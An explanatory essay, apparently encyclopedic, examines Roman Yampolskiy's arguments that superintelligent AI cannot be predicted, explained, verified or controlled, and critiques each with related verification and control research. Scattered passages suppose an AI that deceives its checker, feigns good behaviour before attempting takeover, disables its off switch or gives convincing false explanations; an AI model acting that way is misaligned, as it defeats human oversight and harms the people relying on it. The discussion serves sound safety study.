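# Roman Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be explained, predicted or controlled

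## Who is Roman Yampolskiy, and how did he come to think AI cannot be controlled?

Roman Yampolskiy, born in Riga in 1979, is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and an early researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He argues that people could never stay in control of a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all humans in all domains, because they could not fully predict, explain or verify what it does. He thinks more time and better engineers would not produce a controllable one, because "no such design is possible", as he put it in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his 2024 book. He therefore wants nobody to ever build a superintelligence. The public knows him best for putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99.9%.

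Yampolskiy was not always a pessimist. In his first paper on the subject, he set engineers a task that he now considers impossible. For years afterwards, he collected and criticised proposals for carrying it out, and added some of his own.

### Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

Yampolskiy came to AI from computer security. His 2008 doctorate at the University at Buffalo dealt with intrusion detection (spotting break-ins to a computer system) and behavioural biometrics (recognising people by how they act, such as how they play a game). The same year, he moved to the University of Louisville and founded its Cyber Security Lab. Security engineers assume that somebody is trying to break what they build, and they plan for the worst attack rather than the typical one. Yampolskiy applied the same thinking to AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he examines only the hardest case,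 a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because in fields such as cryptography, he argues, the worst case matters most.

In October 2011, at a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, Yampolskiy presented *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*. He thought machine ethicists were misguided in asking how to give machines the ability to make moral decisions, as were other writers of the time who asked what rights machines should have. He proposed a new science of safety engineering and challenged his colleagues to develop systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better versions of itself, which then do the same.

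He made the case at more length in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), written with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Yampolskiy and Fox complained that machine ethicists wrote about machines of roughly human ability or less. They were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and they did not expect it to stay at the human level for long. An AI that can do everything its engineers do can also take over the work of improving itself, by adding hardware and rewriting its own software. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

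They argued that the usual remedies fail against a machine that powerful. Philosophers could not agree on whether to build in Kantian, utilitarian or religious ethics, and since moral norms differ between societies, no single code would satisfy everyone. Fixed rules, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, cannot cover every situation, and a system cleverer than the people who wrote the rules can find ways around them. Testing is not enough either, because a machine that correctly predicts how people answer moral questions has shown that it knows what they think is right, but not that it will act accordingly.

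The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that robots need not share human values so long as they obey laws that protect human property. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that this might work for early machines of near-human ability. They rejected it for a superintelligence because people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they benefit from cooperating, and an AI far stronger than the state would have neither motive. Their argument is sound if one system becomes that much stronger than everyone else, but it is weaker if there are many AIs that can keep one another in check, a case they hardly considered.

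They wanted a system whose goals cover the whole range of human values and which provably keeps those goals while it rewrites itself. That is a far higher standard than engineers apply to bridges or aircraft, where a very low rate of failure is good enough. Much of Yampolskiy's later pessimism follows from this demand for proof, because a system that is only very likely to be safe does not meet it.

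Yampolskiy also claims to have named the field. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, wrote that he coined "AI Safety Engineering", shortened to "AI Safety", in 2010, and that to the best of their knowledge he was the first to use the phrase in a peer-reviewed publication. (The co-author is a joke. Yampolskiy explained in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI* that he cannot spell and wanted to credit the software that helps him.) Neither the concern nor the pairing of the words was new, however. A footnote in the same paper points to a 1995 article titled "Safe AI—is this possible?", and in 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote of "creating safe AI" in a critique that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2003) quoted on a mailing list in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

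It is also unclear whether the name "AI safety" spread because of Yampolskiy. In *Alignment and safety part one*, one of the founding research directors of the British government's AI safety institute dates its adoption to around 2015 and says it was an attempt to make worries about human extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary problems such as self-driving cars that crash. But Yampolskiy was early, and possibly the first, to use the term in academic print as the name of a research programme.

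### The hopeful years

In a 2013 post, *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy illustrated the danger with a machine ordered to make all people happy. It might drug everyone, lobotomise everyone, or have surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face, choosing whichever was cheapest. By then he had reviewed dozens of proposals for avoiding such outcomes and concluded that "the search is just beginning". He called for a large research effort and advised against relying on any one technique.

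Yampolskiy was both alarmed and hopeful in that post. He did not object to narrow AI, meaning an AI built for one kind of task, such as sorting mail or predicting how proteins fold. But he called research towards AGI unethical, and he proposed review boards, like those that vet medical experiments, with the power to deny such projects money or ban them. Work on safety and control would be exempt.

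The post announced a book, which appeared in 2015 as *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*. Yampolskiy meant it to summarize the state of the art and draw more people into the field. In it he again proposed AI safety engineering as scientific work to supplement the philosophers' debates. Over the same years he studied ways to confine a dangerous AI to a sealed computing environment, which he saw as a way to delay the danger. In 2018 he was still looking for ways to limit AI. He and Michaël Trazzi proposed "artificial stupidity", in which developers would deliberately give a powerful AI weak points. For example, they could bar it from reading or changing its own source code, which would block its most direct route to improving itself. Such limits make an AI less capable, and Yampolskiy came to doubt that the tradeoff was worthwhile. He told Daily Philosophy that giving up some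 of a system's intelligence might gain some control over it, but that this does not seem to work in the long term.

### Catalogues of failure

While he was looking for remedies, he also listed what could go wrong. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he sorted the ways an AI might become dangerous by cause and by timing. People may make it dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment may make it dangerous, or it may become dangerous by changing itself. Each of these can happen before or after its makers deploy it. The examples below are his.

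| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds robot soldiers | A hacker flips a sign in the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, which then tries to maximise the number of cases |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that take no account of human safety | The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | Scientists extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
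| Independently | A "seed" AI improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals | The system behaves well for years, passes every test, then tries to take over |

The grid is a checklist without probabilities, so a message from another civilisation is in the same row as a hardware fault. Yampolskiy admitted that for a self-improving system the line between before and after deployment is "very blurry". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, later used the grid as its starting framework for classifying how, when and why such risks arise.

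Yampolskiy concluded from it, as a security specialist naturally would, that deliberate malice was the greatest worry. A malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well, and critics who dismiss AI dangers as avoidable design errors can't say that about a system designed to be dangerous. He thought the film plot in which a machine wakes up and rebels was probably the least likely path. By September 2026, his emphasis had shifted, and he told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, because nobody would control it.

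The second catalogue listed past AI failures. Yampolskiy compiled it because sceptics told him that AI was safe and caused no problems. The timeline that he and Spellchecker published in 2016 has sixteen entries. They include a nuclear early-warning system that falsely reported an attack in 1983, trading software that caused a trillion-dollar "flash crash" on the stock market in 2010, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and became abusive in 2016. Yampolskiy left out failures due to hacking and listed only the first failure of each kind.

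He drew a rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He conceded that it may seem trivial but thought it useful for forecasting. For example, software that screens job applicants will at some point hire poor performers, and AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. He later told Daily Philosophy that Microsoft could easily have predicted what happened to Tay by reading his paper. The timeline came out months after Tay, but in his 2015 taxonomy he had already noted that IBM's Watson picked up swearing from bad data and warned that any system learning from bad examples could end up "socially inappropriate".

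He also saw an exponential trend in the timeline, but the evidence for it is thin. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, when companies were also deploying far more AI and journalists were covering it far more. Yampolskiy gathered examples partly from his Facebook and Twitter contacts, who would remember recent cases best. The count cannot show whether systems were failing more often or whether there were just more of them. It also treats very different events alike, including a Go program's loss of one game in a 2016 match that it won.

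Daily Philosophy's interviewer also objected that Tay had hardly any intelligence and only parroted its users, so perhaps careless engineers were at fault rather than AI. Yampolskiy agreed that one can blame the designer of a tool, but he argued that people cannot get even simple, narrow systems right, and that it gets worse with an agent, which may solve a problem in a way nobody wanted.

The important step in the argument is from narrow systems to AGI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker reasoned that since an AGI can do everything that narrow AIs do, it will show all of their failures and some new ones. This reasoning covers the kinds of failure a system can have, not how often it fails; a more capable translator usually makes fewer mistakes. But Yampolskiy did not need failures to be frequent. He added what he called the Fundamental Theorem of Security, that every security system eventually fails.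 This is a generalization from a long list of picked locks, escaped prisoners and hacked computers rather than a proven theorem, and it has no time limit. It matters because engineers can try again after an ordinary breach, in which somebody loses money or privacy, but one failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody to try. Security engineers therefore aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, while those working on superintelligence would have to keep it at zero forever. Yampolskiy repeated the argument as sole author in a journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

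### From "safer" to "impossible"

In September 2026, Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realise he was not going to control advanced AI, and that he did not know why this had not been obvious. He said he had worked through the tools that control would require and found each of them impossible.

His publications suggest a less orderly path. In the 2016 paper with the timeline, he had already concluded that all the steps on the road to a friendly AI "are simply impossible". He argued that nobody can write human values into a machine because they are inconsistent and keep changing, and that even with a fixed set of values, nobody could prove that a self-modifying intelligence would go on holding them. At best, engineers would end up with a system that is probably safe. He also dismissed a ban on AGI as unworkable because falling hardware costs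 would let a small team build one in a garage, though he has since changed his mind. That paper came five years after the challenge of 2011, so "almost a decade" fits better if one counts up to *On Controllability of AI*, in which he assembled the full argument. He had therefore reached the conclusion before he had worked out much of the case for it. Mathematicians often work in that order too, but it is a good reason to examine each argument separately.

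He was now looking for impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can do a given thing under stated assumptions. In geometry, for example, no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. The proof rules out all constructions, including those nobody has thought of yet. But it depends on its assumptions, and the task becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it.

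People use the word "impossible" much more loosely than this, so Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from Yudkowsky to specify which sense he means. In one sense, a thing is impossible if somebody has proved from specified axioms that it cannot happen. In the other, "impossible" means only "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the second, weaker sense. He also warned against declaring friendly AI impossible too quickly, because such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever devise, and a single counterexample refutes it.

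Yampolskiy quotes the warning with approval and says he aims to show impossibility in the first sense, using rigorous argument throughout and mathematical proofs "where possible". The qualification matters because a rigorous argument with an unproved premise does not establish impossibility in that sense. He seems to think there is more to do, since in 2026 he was still trying to publish additional proofs for people the existing ones had not convinced.

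Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, follows the order of his argument. After the introduction, one chapter covers prediction, one covers explanation and comprehension, and one covers verification. He argues that people would need all of these to control a superintelligence, but cannot fully achieve them. The fifth chapter is about "unownability", and in the sixth he concludes that AI cannot be controlled. He then returns to his older subjects, with chapters on pathways to danger and on accidents. The remaining chapters cover legal personhood for AI, consciousness, "personal universes", whether humans are themselves general intelligences and, finally, scepticism about AI risk.

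## Why would a smarter AI be impossible to predict, explain or verify?

Yampolskiy makes these claims about any AI much smarter than people, but he considers some better established than others. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), grades unverifiability as proved, unpredictability as proved without full rigour, and Yampolskiy's own arguments for unexplainability and incomprehensibility as unproved.

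### Predicting a stronger player

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even if they know its ultimate goal. To prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, he supposed that a person could accurately predict its every decision. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

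Chess is the standard example. A club player cannot reliably predict a strong engine's moves. If she could, she could play them herself and beat grandmasters. But she can be almost certain that she will lose. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, similarly did not know every move it would play, only that it would try to win.

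Yampolskiy's proof depends on what counts as predicting. Someone with no talent for chess can find out a chess engine's next move by running a copy of it on the same position. One could reply that the prediction then comes from the copy rather than the person, and that outside a game nobody knows in advance what situations the system will face. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. People might still foresee most of a superintelligence's decisions, or the few that are dangerous, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

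Another argument for unpredictability does not depend on a gap in intelligence. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) start from Gödel's and Turing's theorems on the limits of proof and computation, and conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI will show irreducible behaviour. This means roughly that nobody can find out what the AI will do faster than by running it. But quite simple programs can behave this way too, so irreducibility is no special reason to worry about clever ones.

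Safety rarely requires knowing every step. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas tank without following a single molecule, and Yampolskiy makes a similar comparison. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some systems whose fine detail can only be worked out step by step are still predictable in outline.

Yampolskiy's best answer is that people can know what an AI will achieve without knowing how it will do so. There are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority of them are unsafe. Even if people knew that an AI would find a cure for a disease, it might experiment on unwilling patients to find it. Chess engines don't pose this problem because they can only make legal moves, which don't hurt anybody, so the players are safe even if they predict the moves badly.

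Outside chess, somebody would have to guarantee a similar limit on everything the system might do. Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability alone that a 100% safe AI is impossible, but his argument also needs the premise that nobody can guarantee such a limit, which is a claim about verification. He adds that people can still strive for "Safer AI", since they can predict some things about the systems they design.

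### Explaining a refused loan

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Incomprehensibility implies unexplainability.

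Yampolskiy's example is a lender that uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If the network refuses a loan, the lender could give the applicant all hundred facts and every weight in the network (the numbers that determine how much each input counts). That would be accurate, but it is just a copy of the model, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Or the lender could name the two most important facts, say a low income and a recent change of job. The applicant could understand that, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and somebody with the same income and job history may have got the loan.

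The lender could also tell the applicant that the network would have approved her application if her income had been $5,000 higher and everything else the same. This explanation is easy to follow and exact, since anyone can check it by running the network again, but it does not show how the network evaluates other applicants. It may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for people who want to know how a powerful system will behave in untested situations.

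Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that the trade-off is unavoidable. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model and still contain everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as lossless compression. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting all lengths from 0 to N − 1, so any method must leave at least one N-bit string without a shorter version of its own.

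The arithmetic correctly shows that some strings are incompressible, but Yampolskiy does not show that any decision by a real AI is one of them. Trained networks have a lot of structure, and an explanation of one decision can leave out whatever did not affect it. Yampolskiy mentions that an AI could make only decisions it can explain. He rejects this because they would not always be the best decisions, which could itself be dangerous. But people might accept some worse decisions in exchange for explanations.

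His case for incomprehensibility is looser. He writes that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, but other proofs may be too long or too complex for anyone to follow. He compares people to small children who ask where babies come from and are told about the stork. He also predicts that no one could grasp a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. This is weak evidence, since IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure how hard an idea is. People also divide the work of understanding; no single engineer, for example, knows every part of an airliner. He also warns that an AI that knows its listeners well could give them a false explanation that they would find convincing, and this concern is harder to dismiss.

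One way round this is to look inside the system instead of relying on its own explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, arrived at particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers' explanation was more accurate than the model's own, and people can follow it. They could also test their explanations by changing the model's internal activity. When the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they suppressed that concept and it ended the line with "habit" instead.

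However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they uncovered only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also had to study a more readable approximation of the model, which does not always behave like the original. This is the trade-off that Yampolskiy describes. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention is still far more useful than the lender's two-item summary, though both fail his standard of 100% accuracy.

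### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that even if people could prove the safety of a system they do not understand, they could never be certain that the proof was correct. Someone or something has to check the proof, but that checker may be faulty and needs to be checked as well, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. Additional checkers raise the probability that the proof is correct, but never to 100%. Yampolskiy admits that this applies to his own argument, which he says is "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

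The regress applies to everything people check, including pocket calculators, so it cannot show that superintelligence is a special case. It is also compatible with very high confidence. If three independent checkers each miss a certain error one time in a hundred, all three will miss it only one time in a million. Yampolskiy agrees that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", but he remains pessimistic because he wants a superintelligence never to fail. A better reason for caution is that checkers may not be independent. If they all use the same wrong definition of "safe", adding more of them will not help.

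Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a different kind of limit. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never produces harmful output" is such a property, provided that "harmful" has an exact definition.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no checker can correctly judge whether every program is safe. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that submits its own code to the checker and does the opposite of the verdict, causing harm if the verdict is "safe" and behaving perfectly if it is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this program in both cases.

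The theorem does not rule out verifying particular programs. It also allows for a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Such a checker never approves a dangerous program, but it rejects some safe ones.

The main reply is that designers do not need to assess arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from components that have been proved safe, and combining these in ways that preserve the proof. They assume that the AI always finishes its computation and that somebody has written a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. One could then, in principle, test the system on every possible input, but an input of just 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, which is far too many to test. They therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each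 output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default.

Every output that passes the filter is acceptable by the judge's standard, but Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty and leave it to others. They also admit that the guarantee can fail when a model works as an agent, in a loop that may never end, so they would force every agent to stop after a limited number of steps. Even then, a judge that checks one output at a time could miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

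### Self-improvement and fixed rules

Three papers from 2026 try to extend the impossibility results, with mixed success. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. The central theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. The theorem assumes that safety depends only on behaviour, that a program which never answers anything is unsafe and stays unsafe after a rewrite, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

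Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell people whether a system they know is safe today will still be safe after its next rewrite, but this does not follow. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rewrite leaves it able to answer at most one. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now therefore also knows that the rewrite will make it unsafe. The only hard part is finding out whether the program was safe to begin with, and that difficulty was already clear from Rice's theorem.

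Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues that one can check a single finite system, at least in principle, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. That is true, but designers need such a certificate only if their AI could turn itself into any of those systems. Gumbau Mezquita extends the regress of checkers to AIs that supervise other AIs, assuming that every supervisor also rewrites itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that people keep fixed.

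Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) present a firmer result in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They model an AI that proposes changes to itself and a gate, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, that accepts or rejects each change. They prove that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. The proof again uses a saboteur, this time an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they only have to be right two times out of three. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

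They assume that programs may run for any length of time and that an update can make use of the gate's own code. If the gate scores a limited number of proposed updates on a limited test, it can reliably identify those that raise the test score, but a higher test score may not mean a real improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. This is more worrying than the impossibility theorem, because a gate can get around the theorem by rejecting anything doubtful, which loses some progress, but a gate that relies on a limited test may approve one harmful change after another.

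Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and decides by fixed rules whether it may run. Every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden action, the gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching long enough, but no rulebook can clear every safe program. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which the paper, from November 2026, treats as an open problem.

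This theorem, too, assumes unlimited running time. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always reach the right verdict, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them for the whole period. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list instead of classifying every program, if there is a list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to an operating system's kernel, similarly admits only programs that it can prove safe.

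Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises. Only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program among those the simulation could classify. But programs written to do the opposite of a checker's verdict defeated every checker that stopped before the full time limit. The results are therefore reassuring about accidents in ordinary software, but much less so about a superintelligence, which might know how its checker works and have a reason to deceive it.

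### A proof that nobody can read

Mathematics is a test case. In 2016 Yampolskiy could already cite a 200-terabyte computer proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a far more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

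People can therefore verify a result even if they cannot read the argument for it. The regress of checkers still applies, since Lean could contain a bug, but independent checks make that doubt very small. The original proof was also much longer than it had to be. A version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that version too.

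This method would be harder to apply to a superintelligence's proof of its own safety, because nobody has an exact statement of what "safe" means. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line: every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Mathematicians can read that line, agree that it is what Riemann meant, and leave the other 17 million lines to the computer. Engineers can state some narrow safety properties exactly and sometimes prove them, for example that a program never writes to a certain file, but a system could have every property on their list and still do harm that nobody had thought of. A proof about an AI's effects would also need a model of everything the AI might encounter, whereas the zeta function does not depend on the outside world.

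Nobody has yet found an adequate definition of "safe", so a computer could check every line of a safety proof correctly and the system could still be dangerous. This is a better reason to doubt that anyone can verify a superintelligence than either the regress or Rice's theorem. It doesn't show that verification is impossible, because nobody has proved that an adequate definition cannot exist.

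## Why does he say that no form of control would be safe?

An AI might follow orders even if nobody can fully predict, explain or verify it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that always following orders would not make an AI safe, and that an AI that always kept people safe would sometimes have to ignore their orders. He later published a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

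Yampolskiy collected dozens of earlier definitions of the control problem and merged them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution therefore has to provide both safety and control, and he sets out to prove that no type of control does so "with 100% certainty". He insists on certainty because he thinks there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

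The proof concerns the worst case, a single superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy reasons that anyone who could control that could also control anything weaker. But people may be able to control weaker systems even if nobody can control the superintelligence, and he agrees that a program which only plays tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable". He concentrates on the worst case because he expects technical progress to force people to face it eventually.

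### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger wants it to stop.

| Type of control | What the car does | What the car goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | The words and common sense |
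| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet | Its model of what the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could use a workout | Its own view of what is good for the passenger |

He also rejects merging people with AI, because the AI would keep improving while the human brain stayed the same. Eventually the brain would only slow the AI down and would drop out of the partnership.

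To rule out explicit control, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying would mean disobeying, so the AI fails to follow the order either way. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's proof that some statements are unprovable. He distinguishes it from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is merely impossible to carry out.

The paradox shows that no agent, superintelligent or not, can obey every order that people can put into words. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in their survey that the proof also covers humans, and even a person's control over herself. They rate it as less than rigorous and say it holds "under degenerate conditions". It also has little bearing on safety, since an AI that responded to "Disobey!" with an error message would harm nobody. The paradox does not arise for a car that accepts only "stop", "go" and "turn",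 because the car cannot receive the order.

To avoid losing control of an AI, people mostly need a few orders to work every time, above all the order to shut down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that an AI with this property shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. Their result shows that control can be useful without obedience to every conceivable order, though it does not show how to give a superintelligence this property.

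The example of the car on the highway is a stronger argument against explicit control than the paradox, because obeying a command literally can clearly kill people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Yampolskiy's objection as the danger of literal obedience and leaves out the paradox.

### Handing over the decisions

Under delegated control the AI decides, so people are by definition not in control, and Yampolskiy only has to show that they would not be safe either. He argues against Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals.

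Yampolskiy calls present-day humanity H₀ and the humanity that results from this extrapolation H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. The AI would serve H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, whose values H₀ might find unacceptable. The AI would then have to force those values on living people or replace those people with others who shared the values. H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ might conclude that having children is wrong and let the species die out.

This describes a real danger, but it does not refute the proposal. In the proof, Yampolskiy quotes only the first half of Yudkowsky's formula. The second half, which he quotes elsewhere in the paper, limits the AI to wishes that converge and has it extrapolate them "as we wish that extrapolated". People who do not want an AI to replace them could appeal to that clause. Nobody knows how to build such a system, though, so the clause guarantees nothing.

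He also argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since it would otherwise be of little use. This is a mistake, because a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful by knowing more medicine.

His own comparison with babies also weakens his argument. Babies are not in charge, but they are fairly safe because their parents, who are far more capable, usually look after them well. He accepts that losing control to an AI need not threaten human existence. He shows only that people who delegated control to an AI would have to rely on its goodwill.

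### The types in between

Yampolskiy has no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He treats them as compromises between the extremes of explicit and delegated control, each giving up some safety for control or the reverse. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control needs more research, so by their account he has ruled out only explicit control.

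The missing argument starts from the fact that some possible orders are harmful. If the AI carries out a harmful order, it is not safe, and if it refuses, people do not have complete control. So no AI can guarantee both complete obedience and complete safety.

This argument is sound, but it applies just as well to a taxi driver. Passengers don't feel that they have lost control of the journey just because the driver would refuse to run somebody over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also questions whether control means dictating what others do, and mentions that a school teacher can be in control too. The practical question is who sets the rules for which orders the AI refuses, and whether people can change them later. Yampolskiy worries that a superintelligence would set these rules itself.

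Yampolskiy thinks malicious users are an especially difficult problem for anyone who believes AI can be controlled. He argues that if an AI can resist malicious people, everyone else loses control of it too, but that they may lose much more than control if it can't. This assumes that the AI must treat all its users alike. A bank lets customers empty their own accounts but not other people's, and a developer could likewise give different users different powers or require several people to approve a dangerous order. Yampolskiy would reply that these safeguards can fail because hackers steal passwords and insiders betray their employers.

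He also quotes a proof by Dustin Juliano. Somebody who got hold of an AI that engineers had proved safe could remove its safety features and spread the altered copy too widely for anyone to recall, so building one safe AI would not make the world safe. This is a serious problem for any AI that people can copy and run cheaply, but it is a problem of security and policing, and it doesn't prove that no AI can be safe.

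In Yampolskiy's diagram, an AI's autonomy rises with its capability while human control falls. He concedes that designers can choose a point at which they give up some capability to keep some control, and that such a system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree ...". This seems to conflict with his statement that partial safety does not exist, unless the chosen point lies well below superintelligence. He suggests, for example, that a collection of narrow AIs might do much of the work of an AGI and be easier to control.

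### Ashby's law

Besides this proof, Yampolskiy cites results from thirteen fields, from voting theory to physics, and argues that solving the control problem would first require solving several problems that are known to be unsolvable.

One of these results is the law of requisite variety, by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It holds that a regulator's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. Suppose a machine can develop twelve faults and each needs a different repair. An operator who knows only three repairs can fix at most three of the faults. A superintelligence could do a practically unlimited number of things, and people have far fewer ways to respond.

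But only differences that matter to the regulator count under the law. If cutting the power makes all twelve faults harmless, the operator needs one response instead of twelve. Likewise, stopping a superintelligence would take much less variety than steering it, as long as it did not disable the switch. Yampolskiy thinks it might, but he and Brcic list the claim that people cannot switch off an advanced AI as unproved.

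Yampolskiy also uses Conant and Ashby's theorem that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. According to the survey, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

Ashby's remarks on thermostats and similar devices help explain the disagreement. A thermostat turns on the heat only after the room has begun to cool, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly steady, but it still keeps the room comfortable. Engineers accept such small errors because they can correct them, whereas Yampolskiy fears that no one would get the chance to correct a superintelligence's first serious error.

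### Does safety depend on the unsolvable problems?

A problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem that is unsolvable. This logic is valid, but Yampolskiy rarely shows that safety requires solving the problems he cites.

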